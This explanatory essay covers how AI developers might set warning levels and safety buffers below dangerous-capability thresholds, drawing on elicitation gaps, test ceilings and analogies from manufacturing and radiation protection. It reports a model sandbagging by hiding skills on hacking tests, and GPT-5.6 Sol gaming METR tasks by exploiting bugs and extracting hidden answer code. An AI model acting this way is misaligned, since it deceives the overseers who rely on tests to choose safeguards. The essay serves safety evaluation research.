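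SL5 would continue to restrict a company's work after it is in place. It would limit how much data could leave each secure area, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Starting early also does not guarantee that the work will finish in time. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

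### Stopping when the warning comes

A developer could instead stop improving its models when it receives a warning and resume once the safeguards work. Capability would then grow only during the assessment interval, so the warning level in the example could return to 2.8 hours whether the safeguards took six months or two years. If the developer tested continuously and stopped development immediately, it would need almost no buffer.

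Pausing until safeguards are ready means giving up progress. Waiting a month for a classifier may be tolerable, but waiting two years for a secure data centre would mean missing six doublings while competitors carried on. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if careful companies stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. It therefore no longer promises to pause regardless of what others do, though it remains free to do so.

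Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and if it cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. A company with a five-month lead could improve its classifiers in that time, but could not build a data centre.

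Every leading company can make Anthropic's argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic responds by making some of its commitments conditional on competitors taking similar precautions, and by calling for outside bodies to judge whether each company's safeguards are adequate. It also plans, by 15 January 2027, either to publish options for governments to control the pace of AI development or to explain why it has decided not to. Slower progress would make any buffer last longer. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, a buffer built to last one year would last two.

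### Society's lead time

A developer's safeguards protect only its own models. Other companies may later release equally capable models without such safeguards, so the public also needs time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling who develops and uses a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows. It urged governments and others to work on reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

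In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an "adaptation buffer". It runs from the first advanced models with a dangerous capability to the point when that capability becomes widely available. The first model may need an enormous computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner notes that a high-end gaming chip can often run a similarly capable model within a couple of years.

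During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly, and help power companies and hospitals strengthen their computer systems. Toner offers measures like these as examples, not as expert recommendations. Most involve many organisations, so society may need much more lead time than a developer.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay the spread of the capability, for example by keeping their most advanced models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting which dangerous capabilities will arrive soon. A developer's early warning helps with forecasting if it is public. Suppose a warning comes nine months before a model reaches a threshold, and a freely available model reaches the same threshold 18 months after that. A public warning gives society 27 months to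 prepare, while an announcement at the threshold gives it only 18. Theft of the model's weights could shorten either period, so securing them also helps preserve the time society has to adapt.

Toner accepts that the time may still be too short. New techniques could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, or several dangers could arrive at once. Her argument applies only to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

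## How far tests can understate a model, and the size of the whole margin

The warning levels calculated so far assume that a test shows everything a model can do. If it doesn't, the developer also has to allow for the elicitation gap, which is a ratio when capability is measured in time horizons. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours on a test, but a determined user could get it to complete four-hour tasks just as reliably. The gap is then a factor of two, and the developer has to halve the warning level.

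The size of the gap depends on how the testers worked. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one testing configuration unless the researchers explain how they brought out those capabilities.

### Better tools and later training

In the CyberSecEval 2 hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of memory flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold (software that organises how a model works through a task). The model then exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this case to argue that tests can put a lower limit on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Testers have no principled way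 to tell whether they have seen the best a model can do.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine or prompting it to reason step by step. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute a model would need to do equally well without it. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

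Most of the techniques had a gain above five, and some exceeded 20. Toolformer, a small model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a calendar, outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. A single technique with a gain of five would have used up most of the sixfold buffer in effective compute that Anthropic adopted that year.

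The extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to build one. They may do so after the developer has finished testing, using methods that did not exist during testing. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested triggering safeguards below the capability level that developers considered dangerous, for example by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass or the number of tasks a model has to pass.

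Davidson and colleagues' figures were rough because they relied on results from other papers instead of running their own experiments. Researchers also tend to choose benchmarks on which their own technique does well. The largest gain, more than 3,900, came from training a model to follow instructions, but the benchmark measured exactly what the training had rewarded. Many other language benchmarks showed no gain. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques on the same task, so a developer can't estimate its elicitation gap by multiplying the gains together.

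The part of the gap that comes from tools may have shrunk since then. Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might train later models directly for tasks that earlier ones could do only with elaborate scaffolds, though they were very uncertain.

### Too little computing time

More recent measurements have focused on how much computing a model may use during a test. Testers usually limit this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how models performed on the UK institute's cyber tasks under a range of token limits. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the 80 per cent time horizon about sevenfold, from roughly two hours to 14.

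Users can close this part of the gap without technical expertise. AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in simulated attacks on computer networks by up to 59 per cent.

A fixed limit affects long tasks most, because models need more computing for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. AISI estimates that a model needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. One of its simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a developer's threshold is several weeks of human work, testing whether a model has reached it would be very expensive.

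The effect varies widely between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from 2025 and 2026 much larger compute limits than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
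| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks had little room to improve because the usual limits were already high. HealthBench scores barely changed even when models could use about 600 times as many tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. If so, a developer needs a larger margin for hacking than for medical advice.

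Tests can also understate a model's ability if they give it no feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and, in some runs, told them whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Hackers often get similar feedback because they can see whether an attack has worked.

Newer models make better use of large token limits, so the gap tends to widen over time. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that measured its elicitation gap once and reused the result would probably leave too small a margin for its next model.

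If a developer knew the exact gap between cheap and expensive test results, it could keep using cheap tests and adjust the results. For example, it could treat a two-hour horizon on the cheap test as a 14-hour horizon on the expensive one. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive tests from cheaper runs, but until these are reliable, the developer has to run some expensive tests or guess.

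### Deliberate underperformance and small samples

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that recognises a hacking test and hides its skill, leading the developer to choose security that is too weak. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions might bring out a hidden skill, but only if people already have those solutions, so it would not reveal a type of attack that no human had discovered. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites research showing that models can underperform strategically, but neither work estimates how much this adds to the gap, so any allowance for it is a judgement.

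The effect of small samples is easier to quantify. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the model will fail all six slightly more than half the time. A user who tried 30 times would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success.

Some evaluations also use very few tasks. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. AISI has found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a small set of tasks could make a more capable model look weaker than its predecessor.

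A few tasks may still be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that testers need large samples to measure a model's average performance, but not to find the best it can do. Testers watching only a few attempts can help the model past refusals, broken software and other obstacles unrelated to the skill. One success under these conditions is strong evidence of a capability, but a few failures are weak evidence that the model lacks it.

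### When a test reaches its ceiling

A rule-out test uses a model's failures as evidence that it is below a threshold. Once a model passes nearly every task, the test shows only that it is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require. The developer can no longer tell whether the model is just above that level or far beyond it.

METR's time-horizon suite reached this point in 2026. It has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more and none would take more than 30 hours. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. If the model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies where METR has little or no data. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

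Estimates had become unstable even before they reached 16 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that very long tasks are scarce and that METR often has to estimate how long a person would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

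METR (2026) also examined how much the result depended on its statistical choices. When its researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Failures on very short tasks had flattened the curve, and removing them made it steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent sooner. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the estimate to just over seven hours. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models.

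By contrast, ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its human times, would raise the estimates of models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or breaks a task's rules to get a better result. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

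| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

No way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated is fully satisfactory. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

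METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the time-horizon test could not by itself show that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests largely on judgement and partly on evidence from the model's developer.

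AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks, the longest of which would take a person 12 hours, has a similar ceiling. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the hardest tasks within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so raising the limit would reveal little more about these models.

Longer tasks can raise the limit of what a suite can measure. METR added some in November 2026, so the 16-hour limit applies to its older suite. But paying people to complete tasks for comparison costs more as the tasks get longer. METR's new tests also include work that requires judgement, which is harder to mark by computer than a program that either runs or fails. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

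### Adding up the margin

The full calculation adds the elicitation gap, g, to the earlier formula for growth. With a threshold T, an assessment interval D, a lead time L and a doubling time d, the highest safe warning level is

W = T / (g × 2^((D+L)/d))

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. It tests every six months and needs six months to prepare its safeguards. The next table shows the warning level for three doubling times, first with a two-fold elicitation gap and then with the seven-fold gap that AISI found on cyber tasks.

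| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Warning level, two-fold gap | Warning level, seven-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 24 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 10 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 89 days | 17 times | 4.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

The threshold, lead time and two-fold gap in this illustration are invented, and AISI's seven-fold gap comes from one type of task and one pair of token limits.

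A model that scores just under the ten-hour warning level triggers no warning, even though a determined user could already get 20 hours out of it. If capability doubles every four months, the developer's best model could reach about 57 hours in the same user's hands by the next test. That test triggers the warning, but the safeguards take another six months to prepare, and by then the figure could be 160 hours.

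Whether GPT-5.6 Sol triggers a warning depends on where the warning level is set and how cheating is scored. With METR's usual scoring, its 11.3-hour horizon would trigger the ten-hour warning but not the 24-hour one. If cheating counts as success, the model would be past the 160-hour threshold. METR's older suite also could not reliably measure a 24-hour horizon, so a developer using it would have to set its warning level at 16 hours or less, even if the formula gave a higher number.

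### Missed warnings and false alarms

A developer could protect itself against almost any error by choosing a very low warning level, but it would then often prepare safeguards long before it needed them. The three warning levels for a two-fold gap illustrate this trade-off. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that capability doubles every 207 days, a 50 per cent chance that it doubles every four months and a 25 per cent chance that it doubles every 89 days.

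A 24-hour warning level is low enough only if growth is slow. If capability doubles every four months, the safeguards could be up to five months late. A ten-hour level fails only in the fastest case, but if growth is slow, the warning comes about eight months too early. The 4.7-hour level works in all three cases, but its warning could come 16 months too early.

Now suppose that every month of unnecessarily early safeguards costs $10 million. The last two columns show the expected total cost if a missed warning costs $100 million or $1 billion.

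| Warning level | Chance of missing the warning | Expected months too early | Total cost, $100 million miss | Total cost, $1 billion miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 75% | 0 | $75 million | $750 million |
| 10 hours | 25% | 2.1 | $46 million | $271 million |
| 4.7 hours | 0% | 6.2 | $62 million | $62 million |

The ten-hour level is cheapest if a missed warning costs $100 million, and the 4.7-hour level is cheapest if a missed warning costs $1 billion. The two levels cost the same if a missed warning costs about $160 million. These amounts are also invented, but a successful biological attack could cost far more than $1 billion, which favours a low warning level for that danger.

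Where to set the warning level also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for early safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed warning. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore choose a higher warning level than the public would want.

False alarms can do harm that the table leaves out, such as making staff take later warnings less seriously. A developer can reduce this harm by responding in stages. A first warning that comes several months too early matters much less if it leads only to a closer assessment and some planning than if it leads to a pause in training.

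False alarms are more likely when test results overstate what a model can do in practice. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that developers can train a model to do well on a task if it is specified precisely enough to use in a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of no more than a few hours, compared with 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol even under METR's usual scoring. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ.

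A developer that lowers its warning level to allow for a two-fold elicitation gap may be correcting in the wrong direction if the threshold describes real research work. The difference can be larger in other fields. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for its usual software tasks.

### The charge that margins are arbitrary

Barnett and Thiergart argue that safety buffers depend on poorly supported assumptions. The formula lets us examine those assumptions separately, and some are much better supported than others.

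The developer chooses the assessment interval, so it is known as long as the developer keeps to its schedule. Researchers can measure the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed METR's estimate by less than 10 per cent. The choice of which years of data to use matters much more, since changing the doubling time from 207 days to 89 reduces the warning level to a fifth. Testers have measured parts of the elicitation gap in a few fields, but someone still has to judge how much money and skill an attacker would have. Developers can base lead times for software on past projects, but lead times for secure data centres are mostly estimates.

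The threshold depends most heavily on judgement. The formula gives no reason to set it at 160 hours rather than 80, and halving it would halve every warning level in the table. The costs of missed warnings and false alarms are also judgements, as are the probabilities of different growth rates. Critics are therefore right that a developer can't derive its margin from data alone.

Even so, publishing the calculation would make the margin less arbitrary. Two experts might agree on everything except whether the elicitation gap is two-fold or seven-fold. With a four-month doubling time, the first would want a warning level of ten hours and the second just under three. Rerunning the test with a higher token limit could settle much of that disagreement. If the company had published only a general promise to leave a safety margin, the experts might not know what they disagreed about.

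A published formula would also let outsiders see when the margin needed to change and whether the company had changed it. AISI revised its doubling time for cyberattack skills from eight months to 4.7. In the 160-hour example with a two-fold gap, that revision lowers the warning level from 28 hours to 14.

Developers would also need to explain how they elicited their models' capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 50 per cent for its approach to elicitation. The company had listed methods such as fine-tuning and software tools, but it had not shown that its efforts matched what attackers might do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish test results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. A developer that plans to release a model's weights should do this testing first, because it will have no control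 over the model afterwards.

The gap also depends on what access people have to the model. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer running a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and block dangerous improvements, which may reduce the buffer it needs. If someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer do this. Testers can partly prepare for theft by testing a version without its usual refusals, fine-tuned for the dangerous task, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt testers could match a state's resources.

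A more basic objection is that there may be no warning to detect. The formula assumes that a model reaches the warning level some time before the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which a single advance produces the early skill and the dangerous one together. A lower warning level would not help, because the model would show neither skill at one test and both at the next. Developers can look for this pattern by testing a series of older models for both skills and checking how long the easier one appeared before the harder one. A long gap would be encouraging, but it would not guarantee a similar gap in the next model.

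## Alert and action limits in manufacturing and radiation protection

Manufacturers and radiation-safety authorities have used warning levels for decades. Koessler and colleagues compare risk limits for AI with limits in other industries, including UK nuclear power. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those levels, operators have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

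AI developers may be able to copy how other industries choose a warning level and respond to it, but not those figures, because a capability test does not give a probability of death. The analogy holds only where the conditions are similar.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone-equipment maker Western Electric, devised the control chart in 1924 to help factory staff distinguish a real change in a process from ordinary variation. Suppose a machine fills bottles with an average of 500 millilitres. Every hour, an operator measures a few bottles and plots their average on a chart. Even when nothing is wrong, these averages vary with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of two millilitres.

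The chart's central line marks the expected average when the process is steady, and the control limits commonly lie three standard errors to either side, according to SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*. The standard error is the standard deviation of the plotted averages, here 2 millilitres, so the control limits, which are the action limits, are 494 and 506 millilitres. Some charts also have warning limits, which LIMSWiki's *Control chart* puts at two standard deviations, or 496 and 504 millilitres.

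If the averages follow a normal distribution, about 4.6 per cent of samples from a steady process fall outside the warning limits and 0.27 per cent fall outside the action limits. The distribution also determines how long it takes to detect a real change.

| Change in the process average | Average number of samples to pass a warning limit | Average number of samples to pass an action limit |
|---|---|---|
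| None (false alarm) | 22 | 370 |
| One standard deviation | 6 | 44 |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 6 |
| Three standard deviations | 1.2 | 2 |

With hourly samples, the operator gets a false warning about once a day and a false action signal about once every two weeks. If the machine starts overfilling by two millilitres, a sample crosses the warning limit in about six hours and the action limit in nearly two days. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes the choice between limits as a balance between sensitivity and stability, with neither option better in itself.

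Two sets of limits let the operator respond differently to weak and strong evidence. A point outside the action limits is a reason to stop and look for the cause, while a point outside only the warning limits is a reason to take another sample. If the operator also acts on two consecutive points beyond the same warning limit, the average time to detect the two-millilitre shift falls from 44 samples to 26, while false alarms increase from one every 370 samples to one every 278.

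Acting on every warning would be a mistake. Suppose one sample in 20 comes from a machine whose average has shifted by three standard deviations. A point outside the action limits then reflects a real change 91 per cent of the time, close to the general figure of 90 per cent given in a Quality Digest article. A point between the warning and action limits reflects a real change only 30 per cent of the time, so an operator who adjusted the machine after each one would usually disturb a process that was working.

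Checking single points against a limit is also a slow way to detect gradual drift. LIMSWiki gives a rule for stopping production after seven points in a row on the same side of the central line, even if none is near a limit. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* recommends other kinds of chart for real-time monitoring. One common kind adds up successive deviations, so many small ones in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm.

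Control limits describe how a process normally behaves, so a machine can stay within them while putting the wrong dose of a drug into every bottle. Manufacturers therefore need a separate limit based on what the product has to do, and it is this limit that resembles a capability threshold.

### Contamination in sterile drug factories

European rules for sterile medicines, such as injections, combine a limit based on danger with a warning level based on a factory's own history. The current version of these rules, Annex 1 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, took effect in August 2023. The rules apply well beyond Europe because PIC/S (2022), a network of medicines inspectorates, adopted an almost identical text.

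Annex 1 divides clean areas into four grades. Grade A is for the most critical work, such as filling open containers. Staff sample the air and surfaces, let any microbes grow on plates and count the colonies. The maximum action limits for air are 200 colonies per cubic metre in grade D, 100 in grade C and 10 in grade B. In grade A, any growth calls for an investigation.

A firm may choose stricter action limits, and it sets its own alert levels below them. It bases the alert levels on results from the room's initial qualification and from routine monitoring since then, and it reviews them periodically. Annex 1 gives no formula for setting them, but a firm might use the count that 95 per cent of past samples did not exceed. If that was three colonies in a grade B room, a count of four would trigger an alert, even though the action limit is ten.

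After an alert, the firm has to assess the result, follow it up and consider whether to investigate or take corrective action. If a result exceeds an action limit, the firm has to look for the root cause, decide how to correct it and prevent a recurrence, and assess the possible effect on its products. That assessment includes batches made between taking the sample and getting the result, because microbes can take days to grow. Firms also have to look for trends that no single result would reveal, such as several alerts in a row.

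Grade A has no alert level for microbes because there is nothing to count below the action limit. Firms can get earlier warning from airborne particles, which they monitor throughout critical work. The action limit during operation is 3,520 particles of at least half a micrometre per cubic metre, which leaves room for a lower alert level. AI developers have a similar problem when a single success at a dangerous task would be too many, and must look for warning in easier skills or partial results.

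About twice a year, firms also test each sterile process by filling containers with a nutrient broth instead of the drug. The test includes difficult conditions that could occur in real production, much as a capability test should include the methods a determined user might try. If even one container is contaminated, the process fails the test, and the firm has to investigate, review what it has made since the last successful test and normally pass three repeat tests before resuming production.

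### Dose limits and the levels below them

Radiation protection uses several kinds of level, which do different jobs. Doses to people are measured in millisieverts (mSv).

| Level | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | 50 mSv a year for workers at US Department of Energy sites, 20 mSv for adult workers in the UK | The employer must keep doses below it, apart from narrow exceptions |
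| Administrative control level | 20 mSv a year at Department of Energy sites | A senior official should give approval before a worker exceeds it |
| Investigation level | 15 mSv a year in the UK, or lower if the employer chooses | The employer must investigate whether it is doing enough to reduce doses |
| Dose constraint | 0.3 mSv a year to the public from a new source in the UK, where the overall limit is 1 mSv | Planners must design the activity to keep expected doses below it |

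Planners use a dose constraint before anyone has received a dose, to rule out designs that would expose people too much and to leave room below the overall limit for doses from other sources. An investigation level applies after a measurement. An administrative control level comes between the two, since a manager has to decide in advance whether a worker may exceed it.

The US levels come from the Department of Energy's *Radiological Control* (2017), a standard for nuclear laboratories and other sites that contractors run for the department. It uses "shall" for the 50 mSv limit, which is a legal requirement, and "should" for the 20 mSv level, which is recommended practice. Permission to exceed 20 mSv should come from a senior department official or that official's appointee, not from the contractor.

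Each site also sets its own annual level, based on past and expected doses, the amount of work and the site's mission. Nobody should exceed it without written approval from the site's managers and radiation-safety staff. Groups of workers who receive very different doses should each have their own level, because a level that suits people who repair reactors would be too high to reveal a problem among office staff.

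Some of the levels allow for the possibility that the limit itself is wrong. The legal limit for the lens of the eye is 150 mSv a year, but the department recommends considering a control level of 50 mSv for some workers whose heads are the most exposed part of their bodies. In 2011, the International Commission on Radiological Protection concluded that radiation could damage the lens at much lower doses than experts had thought, and it recommended a maximum of 50 mSv in any one year. A site using the lower control level would already have met that annual maximum. This is an argument for AI developers to use a larger buffer when experts are unsure where a threshold should be.

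Other levels limit how fast the dose builds up. If a worker tells her employer she is pregnant, the limit for the fetus is 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy, and the employer should try to keep her dose below 0.5 mSv a month. A month with an unusually high dose is a warning even if the total is still low. A developer could likewise treat an unusually large improvement between two models as a warning, even if both are far below the threshold.

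The 20 mSv level is 40 per cent of the legal limit, but copying that ratio for AI would be a mistake. A worker who receives 50 mSv at a steady rate over a year passes 20 mSv after just under five months, which leaves seven months to act. Moving the worker to another job also stops the dose from rising. In the earlier example with a 160-hour capability threshold, the same ratio would give a warning level of 64 hours. If capability doubled every four months, the best model would go from 64 to 160 hours in just over five months. The developer in that example tested only every six months, so its models could pass both the warning level and the threshold between tests.

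### Models that keep improving

A control chart works for a bottling machine because the machine is supposed to produce the same result every hour. Past samples show what is normal, and an unusual sample suggests something has changed. AI developers, however, are trying to make each model better than the last. If a developer charted its models' scores around their past average, almost every new model would set off the alarm, and the developer would learn nothing new from it.

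A developer could instead chart the difference between each model's actual and forecast results. If it forecasts a time horizon of ten hours, and its past forecast errors have had a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, the upper warning limit would be about 22 hours and the upper action limit about 34. A model with a 25-hour horizon would be a reason to check whether progress had sped up. Several models slightly above their forecasts would be another reason, by the same logic as the seven-point rule.

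Such a chart would have been useful to AISI when two new models exceeded its trend for cyberattack skills. But a chart of forecast errors detects only changes in the pace of progress, and a model that matched its forecast exactly could still cross a capability threshold. The chart would also have few data points; with 14 models, as in METR's January 2026 data, the estimated standard deviation could easily be wrong by a fifth.

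Some AI safety measurements are stable enough for an ordinary control chart. Suppose a developer sends the same 10,000 dangerous requests to its classifier every day, and the classifier normally misses 200 of them. If each miss is independent, the standard deviation is 14, so the warning limit would be 228 misses and the action limit 242. A count above either limit would suggest that an update had weakened the safeguard.

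Developers could use the same method to check their tests. Each time they test a new model, they could also test an old one whose usual score they know. If the old model's score moves outside its limits, the tasks, software or scoring have probably changed, and the new model's result needs to be checked.

### Measurement error and the number of samples

Radiation-safety staff can calibrate an instrument by exposing it to a source of known strength, but AI testers have no model whose true level of dangerous capability they know. As a rough substitute, they could train a model to hide a skill it is known to have, then check whether their usual elicitation methods bring it out. Success would be encouraging, but another model might hide a skill in ways the testers had not thought to imitate.

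Repeated measurements help only with random error. A thousand attempts with poor prompts give a precise estimate of how well the model does with those prompts, but can still underestimate its capability. A factory instrument that always reads too low causes the same problem, but staff can find and correct the error through calibration. The elicitation gap is harder to correct for because it differs between tasks and tends to grow as models improve.

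Random error is also large. With METR's usual scoring, the top of the confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was eight times the bottom, which amounts to a year of progress if capability doubles every four months. A developer could account for this uncertainty by acting when the upper end of the interval, rather than the central estimate, passes its warning level, but this would cause more false alarms.

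AI developers also collect far fewer samples than factories. On a control chart, a shift of one standard deviation takes an average of 44 samples to pass the action limit, which is less than two days of hourly samples but 11 years of quarterly ones. With quarterly samples, even passing the warning limit would take about a year and a half. Many AI improvements are large enough to show up in the first test, but a developer that tests every three months cannot rely on later tests to catch what the first one missed. It therefore has more reason than a factory to respond to a single warning, at least by running further tests.

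Running more tests makes a false warning more likely. Suppose a developer has 20 independent tests and sets a warning limit on each at two standard deviations above the expected result. Even if the model performs exactly as expected, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one test will give a warning. With limits at three standard deviations, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A developer could use the lower limits to decide which tests to repeat and the higher ones to decide when to start on expensive safeguards.

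### Required responses and outside inspection

Required responses are much easier to transfer to AI than the statistics. Under Annex 1, firms should decide in advance what staff will do after an alert and after a breach of an action limit. An AI developer can do the same without a stable process or a precise test. For example, it could commit to repeating the test with stronger elicitation within two weeks of any warning, and to funding work on safeguards if the repeat test confirms the result.

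The Department of Energy's requirement for increasingly senior approval would also transfer to AI. A research manager might approve further training up to the warning level, but the chief executive would have to approve going past it, and the board would have to approve going closer still to the threshold. Each decision would be on record before the model improved further. The weakness is that everyone involved works for a company that benefits from continuing. At a nuclear site, the official who can approve a dose above 20 mSv is outside the contractor's organisation. An equivalent for AI would need a regulator or another outside body with the power to refuse.

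Sites may raise or lower their annual warning levels, which is not a fault in itself. But the dose limit above those levels is fixed in law, so the contractor cannot change it. An AI company that writes its own policy can change both its alert threshold and the capability threshold.

Medicines inspectors provide a further check because they can compare what a firm did with what its procedures required. They also publish how they interpret the rules, so a firm can find out before an inspection what requirements its alert levels must meet. Swissmedic's *Interpretation GMP Annex 1* (2023) gives the general view of Swiss inspectorates for use during inspections. In October 2026, PIC/S, the European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization adopted a joint interpretation of the most important changes to the annex.

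A regulator can inspect a company without approving every detail. The Department of Energy's health and safety office does not have to review each site's radiation manual, but breaking the legal dose limits can lead to enforcement action. Outside AI testers, such as METR and AISI, often have limited time with a model. Checking how a company responded to a warning would be quicker than repeating its tests. An inspector could ask for the date of each warning, the evidence behind any decision to treat it as a false alarm, and the date the safeguards started working. Most of that requires access to the company's records but little expertise in AI.

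## Numerical buffers in company policies and why they were dropped

The first AI safety policies included numbers and dates, which outsiders can check more easily than judgements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each stated how much effective compute could grow before they would test again, and Anthropic also stated the size of its buffer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind later removed these figures.

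### Anthropic's six-fold buffer

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for the next level of danger after every four-fold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic described frequent testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve" as one of the policy's two major components.

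Anthropic "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x". It wanted the buffer to exceed the four-fold growth in effective compute allowed between tests, so that training could continue safely while staff ran them. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, and effective compute grows four-fold before the next. The model is then below the capability threshold by a factor of only 1.5 (6 ÷ 4), and staff have to finish the tests before further training uses up that margin.

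Anthropic planned to pause training after a warning until the safeguards were ready. Its models would not improve while the safeguards were being built, so none of the buffer was set aside for that work. Without a pause, a six-fold buffer would have been too small. If effective compute grew nine-fold a year, it would grow another three-fold during six months of work on safeguards, and the buffer would have to be at least 12-fold.

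Anthropic treated six-fold as a target that it could miss in either direction. If a test gave its warning more than six-fold too early, Anthropic considered the test too cautious and would replace it.

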